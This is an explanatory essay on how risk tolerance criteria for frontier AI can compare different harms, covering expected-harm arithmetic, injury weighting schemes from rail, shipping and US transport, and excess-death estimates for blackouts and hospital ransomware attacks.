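# Common metrics for comparing different kinds of AI harm in risk tolerance criteria

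## Why a tolerance criterion needs a way to compare harms

A risk tolerance criterion is a rule, set in advance, for which combinations of likelihood and severity of harm are unacceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long used such rules. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite both examples and argue that such limits should also inform decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They favor setting limits in advance partly because a company with a finished product has strong incentives to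 find its risks acceptable.

An AI system may contribute to deaths, cause financial loss, disable a power grid, weaken an election system or escape human control. These harms share no obvious unit, a problem that aircraft regulators mostly do not face. A criterion that covers all of them needs either a common metric (a single unit or scale for comparing or adding different harms) or a good reason to do without one.

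### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

Likelihood is the probability of an outcome over a stated period, and severity is the amount of harm if it happens. Multiplying the two for each outcome and summing the results gives the expected harm.

Take an invented case. A developer estimates that in the year after a model's release there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 100 people, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000. The expected number of deaths is

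0.001 × 100 + 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

The release's 0.2 expected deaths a year are under a limit of 0.5, so it passes. If it also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a cyberattack that kills nobody but costs $1 billion, that adds an expected loss of $10 million. Whether the release still passes depends on the exchange rate, which is how much of one harm counts as equal to a given amount of another. At $100 million per death, the loss adds 0.1 expected deaths, and the total of 0.3 is still under the limit. At $10 million per death, the same loss adds 1 expected death, and the total of 1.2 is more than double the limit.

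The two fatal outcomes in this example contribute equally to expected harm, though many people would fear the rarer and larger one more. For fatalities, regulators more often set a separate permitted frequency for accidents of each size. They disagree on those frequencies even though they are all counting deaths. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across industries and jurisdictions.

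### Five kinds of harm, and the trouble with counting each

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines intolerable AI risks broadly enough to include harms to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Most of the harms that a criterion for frontier AI would have to weigh fall into five kinds.

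Deaths and injuries are the easiest harms to count, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies may want to begin with them. But injuries range from a broken wrist to lifelong paralysis, and someone has to decide which deaths to attribute to the model. That depends on whether the victims would have died without it, whether the baseline includes competitors' models, and whether a one-year period is long enough, given that a biological weapon may take several years to develop.

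Economic damage is already measured in money, but analysts still have to decide what to include. A fraud victim loses money that the fraudster gains, whereas a fire that burns down a factory destroys wealth. Losing a thousand dollars hurts a poor household far more than a bank. Analysts must also decide which consequences are too indirect to count. One definition that Koessler and colleagues offer as an example includes harm to users and harm by malicious actors but excludes harm to workers displaced by AI systems.

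When infrastructure fails, most of the harm usually comes from the lost service rather than the damaged equipment, so a measure has to combine how many people lost a service, which service it was, and how long the outage lasted. Much of this harm is also counted under other categories, such as deaths in hospitals without power or lost economic output, so an analyst who lists the outage as a separate harm may count it twice.

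Damage to democratic institutions is often gradual. Trust in elections can decline over years, with AI as one of many causes, and such damage is hard to express in a formula that needs an outcome and a probability. People also disagree about which changes count as damage, and the definition above doesn't specify to whom a change must be "unwelcome".

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that affect them. It has almost no accident record, and its severity could vary widely. Engineers might shut down a runaway system within an hour, or the episode might end in human extinction, and experts disagree about how severe it would be. It is also unclear whether losing control is a harm in itself or only leads to other harms.

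Some writers conclude that a few of these harms cannot be quantified at all. Koessler and colleagues take the milder view that the criterion should still include harms that are hard to measure, such as disinformation and societal disruption, but that someone must first develop suitable metrics for them.

### The argument for using the same units

The best-known argument for a common metric in this field is consistency. A developer who sets limits directly on model capabilities, such as one for autonomy and one for persuasion, cannot tell whether the two limits permit the same amount of risk. One might allow a hundred times as many expected deaths as the other without anyone intending it. Safety staff and money then go to the area with the stricter limit, where they may prevent less harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk limits can use the same units for different dangers, such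 as expected fatalities or dollars of economic damage for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. The developer can then set the limits at the same level, which makes safety spending consistent.

They note that a company could get this benefit without any limits, merely by estimating its risks in the same units and spending accordingly, which weakens the argument somewhat. Equal limits also do not guarantee that money goes where it prevents the most harm, because one risk may be cheap to push far below its limit while another is expensive to bring down to it. But both points concern the limits, and a common unit is necessary with or without them.

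A numerical limit for each risk is not enough if the limits use different units. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses developers' safety policies against a checklist. Its example of a well-defined tolerance uses economic damage for cybersecurity and fatalities for chemical and biological risks. That would be a real improvement on vague wording, but a developer still couldn't tell whether its cyber limit was stricter than its biological one without an exchange rate between dollars and deaths.

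### Scope, and the lesson of the rocket launches

How strict a limit should be also depends on how much it covers. A limit on deaths from biological attacks alone should be lower than a limit on deaths from every AI-related cause, because biological attacks are only one of those causes. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with US rocket launches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, used to cap the expected number of casualties at 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast waves that travel far from an explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single cap of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, for all three combined. The old caps added up to 90 in a million, so the overall limit barely changed.

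The merger did make it possible to trade one hazard against another. A launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other two hazards would have exceeded the old debris cap, but its total of 60 in a million passes under the new combined cap. Merging the caps required no exchange rate, because all three hazards were already measured in casualties.

The FAA's new limit also shows how imprecise risk estimates can be. The limit is expressed to one significant figure, so a calculated risk of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. ACTA, a firm that had built a tool for computing the uncertainty in such estimates, objected that this put the effective limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA answered that the estimates are too imprecise to justify a second digit, because valid methods gave failure probabilities from under 2% to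 over 4% for the Delta II, a rocket with nine failures in 227 launches. Estimates of AI risk are unlikely to be more precise, since they rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement, with little data from past incidents. An exchange rate between harms that is wrong by half may therefore be among the smaller errors in the calculation, but one that is wrong by a factor of ten is not.

The eCFR's *Safety criteria*, which contains the FAA's launch rules as they stood in August 2026, sets a combined casualty limit and a separate limit for critical assets. These are assets that federal agencies own or depend on. The probability that such an asset stops functioning must not exceed 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload. Individual members of the public have their own limit of 1 in a million per launch. The rules contain no rate for converting lost assets into casualties. Even with thousands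 of past launches to learn from, the FAA added up hazards that harm people in the same way but kept infrastructure separate.

### What different scales allow

Numbers on a severity scale can look alike and support very different arithmetic. Statisticians distinguish three types of scale that matter here.

| Type of scale | What the numbers carry | Average them? | Add them across events? | Multiply by a probability? |
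|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | No | No | No |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Yes | Not if the number of events varies | Only within an average over all outcomes |
| Ratio | Order, differences and a true zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Moderate", "severe" and "catastrophic" form an ordinal scale. An assessor may label them 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 2 and 10 would keep the order just as well. Two severe events have the same average as one moderate and one catastrophic event under the first set of labels (2), but a lower average under the second (2 versus 5.5), so the comparison depends on which labels the assessor chose. Multiplying a label by a probability to get a risk matrix score fails for the same reason.

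An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius. Averages on it make sense, including averages weighted by probability, but the familiar formula of likelihood times severity assumes a true zero. Suppose one risk is a 10% chance of a harm that scores 40, another is a 50% chance of a harm that scores 6, and the absence of harm scores 0. Likelihood times severity gives 4 and 3. An interval scale permits adding ten to every score, which changes the products to 5 and 8 and reverses the ranking. Restoring the original order requires including the outcome in which no harm occurs, which now scores 10, and this gives full averages of 14 and 13.

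Deaths, dollars and years of life are measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one amount is twice another or to add amounts on the same scale. 1,000 deaths are ten times as many as 100, but whether they are exactly ten times as bad is an ethical judgement.

### Ranking, adding and testing against a limit

People want a common metric for three different jobs, and a metric can be good enough for one of them and useless for another.

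Ranking risks is the least demanding use of a common metric. An ordinal scale is enough if two outcomes are equally likely, and an interval scale may be enough if they are not. Rough exchange rates between harms often suffice. In the invented example, the cyberattack has an expected loss of $10 million and ranks above each of the fatal outcomes at any rate below $100 million per death. A developer deciding what to work on next therefore doesn't need to choose between rates of $10 million and $50 million per death.

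Adding risks together lets a developer compare two packages of safeguards by the total harm that remains under each. This requires a ratio scale, an exchange rate for every kind of harm in the sum, and care not to count the same harm twice.

Testing a total against a limit requires all of that, plus a limit with the same unit and scope. The exchange rate can then decide whether the total passes. At $50 million per death, the example comes to 0.4 expected deaths and passes the limit of 0.5, but at $10 million it fails, even though the ranking is the same. The rocket case suggests another mistake, which is to apply a limit that a regulator derived for deaths alone to a total that also includes converted financial losses. That limit will be too strict, so whoever widens the scope has to reconsider the level.

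### Where developers stand, and five answers

Frontier developers mostly do none of this explicitly. Their safety frameworks, which set out how they manage severe risks, rely on capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found none that expressed tolerance as a product of severity and probability. The frameworks mostly described harm in words such as "severe", although a few developers gave numbers of deaths or sums of money. Google DeepMind expressly attached no risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic has since issued a new version of its framework, in February 2026, and OpenAI was revising its own in August, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*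 (Constantin, 2026) reported. Capability thresholds remain in use, however. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed the company's model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This describes Astra's ability but doesn't estimate how much damage to expect from it.

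There is a sensible reason for the practice. Koessler and colleagues themselves regard estimates of AI risk as too unreliable to decide a release, and recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. But a capability threshold still implies some level of acceptable harm, even if nobody has written it down. Capability measures can also be hard to compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common industry limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but acknowledges that its values are hard to compare between laboratories, as InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

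There are five main positions on how to compare harms. One is to count deaths and convert injuries and other losses into fatality equivalents, amounts of non-fatal harm that count as one death. Another is to count healthy years of life lost, so that the total reflects illness, disability and the victims' ages. Economists tend to prefer money, and infer the value of mortality risk from what people give up for small reductions in it. Many risk managers instead give each kind of harm its own severity classes, such as "severe" or "catastrophic", and compare the classes using explicit weights. The fifth position is that at least some harms should have separate limits, with no trading between them.

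## Counting injuries as fractions of a death

Deaths are the easiest unit to defend. Doctors rarely disagree about whether someone has died, and a count of deaths can stay the same even when the rates calculated from it are revised. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, revised its fatal injury rates for 2020/21 and 2021/22 because a population survey was reweighted, but the number of deaths did not change, according to HSE's *Revision log*. Regulators already use deaths in their safety limits, as the British nuclear example shows, so a developer that uses them too can compare its own limit with decades of precedent.

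The total still depends on which deaths are included. The trade magazine RailStaff reported 55 deaths on British railways in 2012/13, a figure that excluded 238 suicides. Time limits also differ. On British railways, a death counts if it occurs within a year of the accident, while under the US injury scale described below, someone who dies after more than 30 days counts as a case of unsurvivable injury.

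The bigger weakness of counting only deaths is that it ignores injuries. A crash that kills two people and injures hundreds scores the same as one that kills two and hurts nobody else. Safety-critical industries have mostly dealt with this by converting injuries into fatality equivalents.

### Four sets of weights

Britain's rail industry uses a measure called fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI), which the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, maintains. RSSB's *GB mainline railway*, a set of definitions, equates one death with any of the following:

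- 8 "specified" injuries to on-duty staff, a list that includes amputations and most broken bones
- 40 "severe hospital" injuries, meaning that a passenger, a member of the public or an off-duty worker went straight from the scene to hospital for treatment
- 100 other staff injuries that prevent normal work for more than seven days
- 1,000 lesser injuries

The rail regulator, ORR, still uses the measure to track actual harm, according to its *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2024 to 2025*.

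The EU uses a simpler rule for railways, which counts one serious injury as 0.1 deaths and ignores lesser injuries, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)*. The agency's *Serious injury (seriously injured person)* defines a serious injury as one that puts someone in hospital for more than 24 hours. The measure also covers only "significant" accidents. *Common Safety Indicators*, an annex to EU railway safety law, defines these as accidents that cause at least one death or serious injury, damage of €150,000 or more, or major disruption, such as six hours without trains on a main line. A derailment that bruised 400 people might therefore not be counted.

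In shipping, the weights come from the guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), the method that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, uses to evaluate proposed safety rules. The guidelines' example table counts a minor injury as 0.01 equivalent fatalities and a severe injury as 0.1. The table appears in *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), a joint proposal from Germany and IACS, the association of ship classification societies, which set technical standards for ships. The Polish Register of Shipping, one such society, gives the same ratio, equating 10 severe or 100 minor injuries with one death, and defines an injury as severe if it requires hospital treatment.

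American transport agencies use six levels of the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), from minor to unsurvivable. Analysts usually classify a casualty by their worst injury, whose level is called the maximum AIS, or MAIS. The US Department of Transportation (2011) assigned each level a fraction of the value of preventing a death.

A hypothetical accident causes 2 deaths, 30 serious injuries and 400 minor ones. Each serious injury is a bad fracture (MAIS 3) that puts someone straight into hospital for several days. The minor injuries are bruises (MAIS 1) that need no hospital visit or time off work.

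| Scheme | Weight of one injury, in deaths | Deaths + serious + minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths alone | None | 2 + 0 + 0 | 2.00 |
| British rail, victims are passengers | Severe hospital 0.025; non-severe 0.001 | 2 + 0.75 + 0.4 | 3.15 |
| British rail, victims are on-duty staff | Specified 0.125; over seven days off 0.01; non-severe 0.001 | 2 + 3.75 + 0.4 | 6.15 |
| EU rail | Serious 0.1 | 2 + 3 + 0 | 5.00 |
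| Shipping (IMO example) | Severe 0.1; minor 0.01 | 2 + 3 + 4 | 9.00 |
| US transport | MAIS 1: 0.003; 2: 0.047; 3: 0.105; 4: 0.266; 5: 0.593; 6: 1.000 | 2 + 3.15 + 1.2 | 6.35 |

The highest total is nearly three times the lowest weighted total. The EU and shipping schemes give serious injuries the same weight, so the difference between their totals comes entirely from the bruises. Under the shipping weights, the 400 bruises together count for twice as much as the two deaths.

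The British figures also depend on who was hurt. A track worker's broken ankle counts five times as much as a passenger's, probably more because of the records available than because of any view about whose injuries matter more. The staff category lists specific serious injuries, while the passenger category includes everyone who went to hospital from the scene for treatment, even those who went home an hour later, so its average injury is milder.

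The American total depends heavily on what "serious" means. If the 30 serious injuries were rated MAIS 5 ("critical") instead of MAIS 3, the total would be 21, well above any other in the table.

### A logarithmic version

The IMO table also turns equivalent fatalities into a severity index, on which each extra point means ten times as much harm. Germany and IACS proposed adding the formula behind it, together with one for frequency:

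severity index = 3 + log₁₀(equivalent fatalities)

frequency index = 6 + log₁₀(accidents per ship per year)

The invented accident, at 9 equivalent fatalities, scores 3.95. If it happens once in 1,000 ship-years, its frequency index is 3, and the two add up to 6.95. Unlike the arbitrary labels of an ordinary risk matrix, these numbers can meaningfully be added. They are logarithms, so adding them is the same as multiplying the original quantities, and the sum is the expected harm on a logarithmic scale.

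The index can also cover far larger disasters. The example table stops at 4, for accidents with multiple deaths, but Germany and IACS suggested higher values for higher death tolls. By their formula, 10,000 deaths would score 7. However, rounding to whole points loses a lot of information, since neighbouring classes differ by a factor of ten.

### Where the weights come from

Some of the weights are conventions. The IMO guidelines present their table only as an example that users should adapt, and Germany and IACS wanted the word "example" in bold and underlined so that nobody would mistake the table for a standard. The EU's weight of one-tenth for a serious injury comes from a 2009 European Commission decision on how to judge whether national railways meet their safety targets. No accident statistics could establish how many serious injuries are as bad as a death, although the European Union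 Agency for Railways calls ten serious injuries and one death "statistically equivalent". In 2007 RSSB began a research project, *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries (T440)*, to develop weights with "clear robust justification", which suggests that the industry wanted a firmer basis for the weights than the convenience of round numbers.

Another source of weights is willingness to pay. Researchers estimate how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of a particular injury, and how much for the same reduction in the risk of death. If the answers are £5 and £50, the injury counts as 0.1 of a death. This weight reflects anything people care about, including pain, lost earnings and disfigurement. It also depends on their ability to reason sensibly about tiny probabilities, which is doubtful.

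The FAA, which uses the US fractions in its economic analyses, explains that the fraction for each severity level reflects estimates of the quality and quantity of life lost to a typical injury at that level, as a share of the value of an avoided death. For example, an injury that permanently takes away a tenth of the quality of life of someone with 40 years left to live has a weight of 0.1. If they recover after one year, they lose a tenth of one year out of 40, and the weight is 0.0025.

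That calculation treats all years alike, but the Department of Transportation discounts later years. It uses a rate of 4%, between the 3% and 7% that the White House budget office recommends. At that rate, the 40 remaining years count as about 20, so the weight of the one-year injury roughly doubles, to 0.005. The weights in the American table, though given to three decimal places, therefore depend partly on a choice about discounting and partly on judgements about how bad each disability is. Those judgements are also a problem when analysts count healthy years of life directly.

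The American scheme accounts for willingness to pay through the value of a statistical life, which doesn't affect the fractions themselves. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, web page updated in 2026) puts this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Multiplying it by an injury's fraction gives the injury's value in dollars.

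The derived fractions partly support the conventional ones. The American weight for a MAIS 3 injury is 0.105, very close to the conventional one-tenth. For minor injuries it is 0.003, about three times the British rail weight and a third of the shipping weight. But a single weight for "serious" injuries represents them poorly, because their American weights range from 0.105 to 0.593.

### Psychological trauma

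Of these schemes, only British rail's gives psychological trauma an explicit weight. Under the current definitions, a case of shock counts as one-hundredth of a death if it keeps a member of staff from normal work for more than seven days, the same weight as a physical injury with that effect. Any other case of shock counts as one-thousandth. Shock that keeps a train driver off work for eight days after a fatal collision thus counts ten times as much as shock that keeps a passenger who watched it off work for a year.

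The older definitions were based on what the person had seen. Witnessing a death or a train accident had a weight of 1/200, and a verbal assault or a near miss had a weight of 1/1,000. Fifty unhurt passengers who watched people die in the invented accident would add 0.25 fatality equivalents under the old rule and 0.05 under the current one. Time off work is easier to verify than distress, but it misses distress that no employer records.

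Both versions apply to passengers only if they have no physical injury, so someone with a bruise and lasting trauma is counted only for the bruise. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* similarly classes shock as a "slight" injury, alongside sprains. This may be tolerable for transport accidents, where most of the harm is physical. But an AI system used for harassment or blackmail could cause severe distress without physical injury, and most of these schemes would count that harm as zero.

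### When the weights or the definitions change

Britain's rail industry changed its injury categories and their weights on 21 January 2021, mainly to match the categories in the 2013 national injury-reporting regulations (RSSB, *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries*, 2021). Under the old weights, one death equalled 10 major injuries, 200 of the more serious minor injuries or 1,000 of the less serious ones.

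This administrative change altered some of the weights substantially. A passenger who went straight to hospital and stayed for two days used to count as 0.1 deaths and now counts as 0.025. One who went straight to hospital and left the same afternoon with a minor injury used to count as 0.005 and now also counts as 0.025. The invented accident scores 5.4 under the old weights. Under the new weights, its score is 42% lower if the victims are passengers and 14% higher if they are staff.

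Shifts of that size matter when the required reduction in risk is small. According to ORR, the British government required a 3% reduction in both passenger and workforce risk for 2009 to 2014, and the industry measured that risk in FWI. RSSB has kept both the old and new scores in its database. Chenneour-Adams, in *RIDDOR 2013 Injury definitions*, notes that the field without a year in its name still returns the old score so that existing reports continue to work. An FWI figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which weights produced it.

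In 2011 the US Department of Transportation updated its fractions in light of recent research on quality-adjusted life years, and its 2013 guidance left them unchanged. In shipping, the ratio of 1 to 10 to 100 has lasted longer than the dollar values attached to it. The 2024 proposal from Germany and IACS backed raising the sum worth spending to avert one death from $3 million to $8.7 million, but proposed no change to the injury ratio. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) records that the IMO has since approved a further revision of the guidelines.

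Weighted totals can change even when the weights don't, because they depend partly on how injuries are classified as serious. British police officers used to judge the severity of road injuries themselves. Many forces now select injuries from a fixed list, and the worst one determines the severity. By 2016 about half of English forces had switched, and the share of injuries classed as serious rose with the new system, according to the Welsh Government's *Chief statistician’s update* (2026). The rise came from the change in recording, not from a sudden increase in danger on the roads. According to the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain*, the new method should be more accurate. The guide also describes how statisticians adjust for the change.

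Workplace injury statistics have a similar break. In April 2012 the threshold for reporting a less severe injury to a worker rose from more than three days off work to more than seven, and HSE's *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes* urges caution with comparisons across the affected years. Injury weights can still be useful, but a criterion that includes injuries needs a fixed definition of each class as well as a fixed weight. Deaths are an easier measure to use because they need much less defining.

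### When the total falls and deaths rise

A weighted total can fall in a year when more people die. On British railways in 2012/13, total harm to staff fell by 8%, from 24.5 to 22.6 FWI, while staff deaths rose from one to two. Total harm to passengers rose by 7%, from 42.7 to 45.8 FWI, while passenger deaths fell from five to four. RailStaff reported that the passenger increase came mainly from major injuries, mostly slips, trips and falls in stations.

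This follows from accepting that enough injuries can outweigh a death, though it may look like a defect. The result could still depend on the weights, which might be wrong. Among staff, injuries and shock fell from 23.5 to 20.6 fatality equivalents. That reduction of 2.9 outweighs one additional death unless the weights are about three times too high. For passengers, non-fatal harm rose by 4.1, so the weights would have to be about four times too high to reverse the result.

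Errors of that size are quite possible. The 2021 revision cut the weight of a passenger's longer hospital stay to a quarter of its old value, though it also raised the weight of brief hospital visits. So the staff result is moderately robust and the passenger result somewhat more so, but neither would persuade anyone who rejected the weights. Publishing the deaths next to the total, as RSSB did, at least lets readers see when the two lead to different conclusions.

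### A rough weight or zero

The best reply to all these complaints is that leaving injuries out gives them a weight of zero, which is harder to defend than any figure in the table. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards, one that would prevent a single death and another that would prevent 60 serious injuries. Counting only deaths favors the first, but the second is better if a serious injury has any weight above 1/60, or about 0.017. Although the table's weights for a serious injury differ by a factor of five, the lowest is 0.025, so every scheme favors the second safeguard.

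An analysis can also allow for injuries without counting them. The $8.7 million per death averted proposed for shipping is meant to cover the injuries and ill health that usually accompany a death. When an analysis concerns deaths only, Germany and IACS would halve the figure to $4.35 million, assuming that deaths and injuries each account for half of the harm. British railways came close to that split in 2012/13, when deaths made up 55 of the 122.3 fatality equivalents, but among passengers deaths made up only 4 of 45.8. Such an allowance works for accidents that resemble the ones it was based on. It would be a poor guide for AI, where an engineered pathogen and a faulty medical chatbot could produce very different numbers of injuries per death.

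The reply is weaker for minor harms, and AI systems can reach many people. If a widely used system caused 10 million minor injuries, the harm would count as zero deaths under the EU weights, 10,000 under the British rail weights, 30,000 under the American ones and 100,000 under the shipping ones. The choice of weights alone could determine whether an AI system meets a tolerance limit. For serious injuries, a weight of about a tenth of a death is a reasonable start, with higher weights for the gravest cases. For minor injuries, a developer would do better to show the result at several weights and report deaths separately.

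## Converting infrastructure failure and economic loss into deaths

Injury weights only work for bodily harm. If a cyberattack shuts down a power grid or destroys $10 billion of wealth, an analyst who wants to keep deaths as the unit can either measure how many people die because of the outage or estimate how many die because the loss has made people poorer.

### Deaths in a blackout

Many deaths caused by blackouts are not recorded as blackout deaths. In February 2021, when a winter storm brought down much of the Texas power grid, 80-year-old Julius Gonzales drove to his regular dialysis appointment and found the clinic closed because it had no electricity. He died early the next morning, after a night in a freezing house. BuzzFeed News reported that his death certificate listed the cause as cardiovascular disease.

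Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, which are the actual number of deaths minus the number expected in the same period without the event. They estimate the expected number by fitting a statistical model to past death records, accounting for the season, the long-term trend and sometimes the weather.

Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, used this approach for the New York City blackout of 14 and 15 August 2003, with data from 1987 to 2005. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%, or about 90 excess deaths in total. The estimate for accidental deaths is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%), and the estimate for other deaths is less so (12% to 41%). The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* lists possible causes, such as medical equipment that people could not charge, the lack of air conditioning on a hot day, and the strain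 of living without elevators.

Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly elevated for the rest of August after the blackout. If the blackout had only killed people who were about to die anyway, deaths should have dipped below normal soon afterwards.

The Texas outage was much deadlier than Spain's 2025 blackout. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in the worst week in Texas, with a range of 426 to 978. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) estimate that the blackout of 28 April 2025, which lasted about ten hours, led to 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal, which lost power at the same time.

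### Why estimates for the same event differ

The official toll in Texas was 246, about a third of the BuzzFeed estimate. Texas DSHS (2021), the state's health department, included a death only if a medical certifier had verified its connection to the storm, which leaves out people like Gonzales. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who specialises in excess mortality, put the toll at 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). The health department correctly replied that its figure was a count and his a statistical exercise, but a count that misses most of the deaths is a poor basis for a risk estimate.

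Excess deaths have the opposite problem, because they include deaths from anything unusual that week, which in Texas meant extreme cold as well as the outage. Deaths did not spike in neighbouring states that had the storm but no widespread outages, so the power failure was probably the main cause in Texas.

*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha et al., 2021) compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that kept it. In the homes that lost power, mortality was about 25% higher in the first week and about 10% higher over 30 days. Because all the homes went through the same storm, the comparison helps separate deaths caused by the outage from deaths caused by the storm itself.

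The evidence from Texas nursing homes is weaker. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland et al., 2025) followed 45,439 residents of 1,174 homes. Weekly mortality fell after the storm, mainly because of COVID-19 vaccines, but it fell by 0.13 percentage points less in homes that had lost power or water than in homes that had not. With some 8,000 residents affected, that is roughly 40 additional deaths over the four weeks studied. Homes that lost only power showed no significant difference. However, the analysis left out the week of the storm and the week after it, when most deaths from the cold would have occurred.

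Two excess-death estimates for the same country and the same three days can have similar totals but differ by age group. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates 147 excess deaths, with a range of −35 to 330, using Spain's mortality monitoring system. That total is close to Konstantinoudis and Riou's 167, but 94 of the 147 deaths were among people aged 65 to 84, whereas Konstantinoudis and Riou found 50 in that group and 99 among people over 84. The teams used different models, and Konstantinoudis and Riou criticised the earlier model for leaving out the pandemic years instead of modelling their effects.

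García-García and colleagues were also more cautious about the cause. They examined 162 days from the same weeks in six years, and 11 of those days had a larger three-day excess than the day of the blackout. Excesses of this size therefore sometimes occur without a blackout.

The estimate also depends on the length of the period. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate only 72 excess deaths in Spain, with a range of −202 to 319. They suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they would have otherwise, though the extra days also add noise.

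### From past blackouts to a future one

A risk tolerance criterion covers possible future events, so a developer needs a rate that can be applied to a scenario. One crude rate is deaths per million person-hours without power. The populations and durations below are rounded. The Texas row is based on a University of Houston finding, reported by BuzzFeed News, that over two-thirds of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours.

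| Blackout | Excess deaths | People affected | Hours without power | Deaths per million person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | 702 | 20 million | 42 | 0.8 |
| New York City, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | 24 | 0.5 |
| Spain, 2025 (three days) | 167 | 45 million | 10 | 0.4 |
| Spain, 2025 (full week) | 72 | 45 million | 10 | 0.2 |
| Portugal, 2025 (three days) | 6 | 10 million | 10 | 0.06 |

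Suppose an attack cuts off power to 10 million people for three days, or 720 million person-hours. These rates imply between about 40 and 600 deaths. The range is wide, but a developer could still use it to group the scenario with accidents that kill dozens or hundreds of people.

The rates are a poor guide to much longer outages, in which hospitals may run out of generator fuel and water systems may fail. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, large parts of the island had no power for months. The authorities first reported 64 deaths but later accepted an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths over about six months, according to BuzzFeed News. Some of those people died because of the hurricane itself rather than the outage, and nobody knows exactly how many.

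### Hospitals under attack

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's systems until it pays. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared these hospitals with others that were attacked at least five weeks later. This is sensible because hospitals that become targets may differ from other hospitals in size or computer security.

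Neprash and colleagues found that the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of a ransomware attack on a hospital and took up to three weeks to recover. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by 34–38%. If 3 in 100 of these patients would normally die, that is about one additional death per 100 patients. The mortality estimate doesn't cover people who needed a hospital that week and had to go elsewhere or wait, so the total number of deaths may be higher.

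These results are a problem for any criterion that measures cyber risk in dollars and biological risk in deaths, as in the example from Stelling and colleagues. Patients die as a result of attacks carried out for money, and a limit on economic damage alone would leave those deaths out.

### Deaths from lost income

People with lower incomes die younger on average. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney's *Mortality risks induced by economic expenditures* (1990) examined what would follow if low income were itself a cause of early death. It concluded that some expensive safety rules might kill more people than they save, because the people who pay for them have less to spend on other things. In *Mortality Risks Induced by the Costs of Regulations* (1994), he described how lost income could lead to deaths. People may buy less health care and less safety, suffer stress after losing a job, or smoke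 and drink more. Each person's risk rises only slightly, but across millions of people the increases add up to deaths. The same reasoning applies to money lost in a cyberattack or a financial crash.

*Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations* (Keeney, 1997) uses US data on income and mortality to estimate that costs cause one death per $5 million if everyone pays the same amount, and one per $11.5 million if people pay in proportion to their income. Equal payments cause more deaths because they take a larger share of a poor household's income.

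The weak point of Keeney's model is its assumption that lower income causes higher mortality. Illness can also reduce income by stopping people from working, and education may affect both health and income. To the extent that these explain the correlation between income and mortality, losing income causes fewer deaths than the model predicts. Keeney made his 1990 results conditional on the assumption that the relationship is causal, and he described an early threshold as "for illustrative purposes only", according to Reason's *Regulation* (1992).

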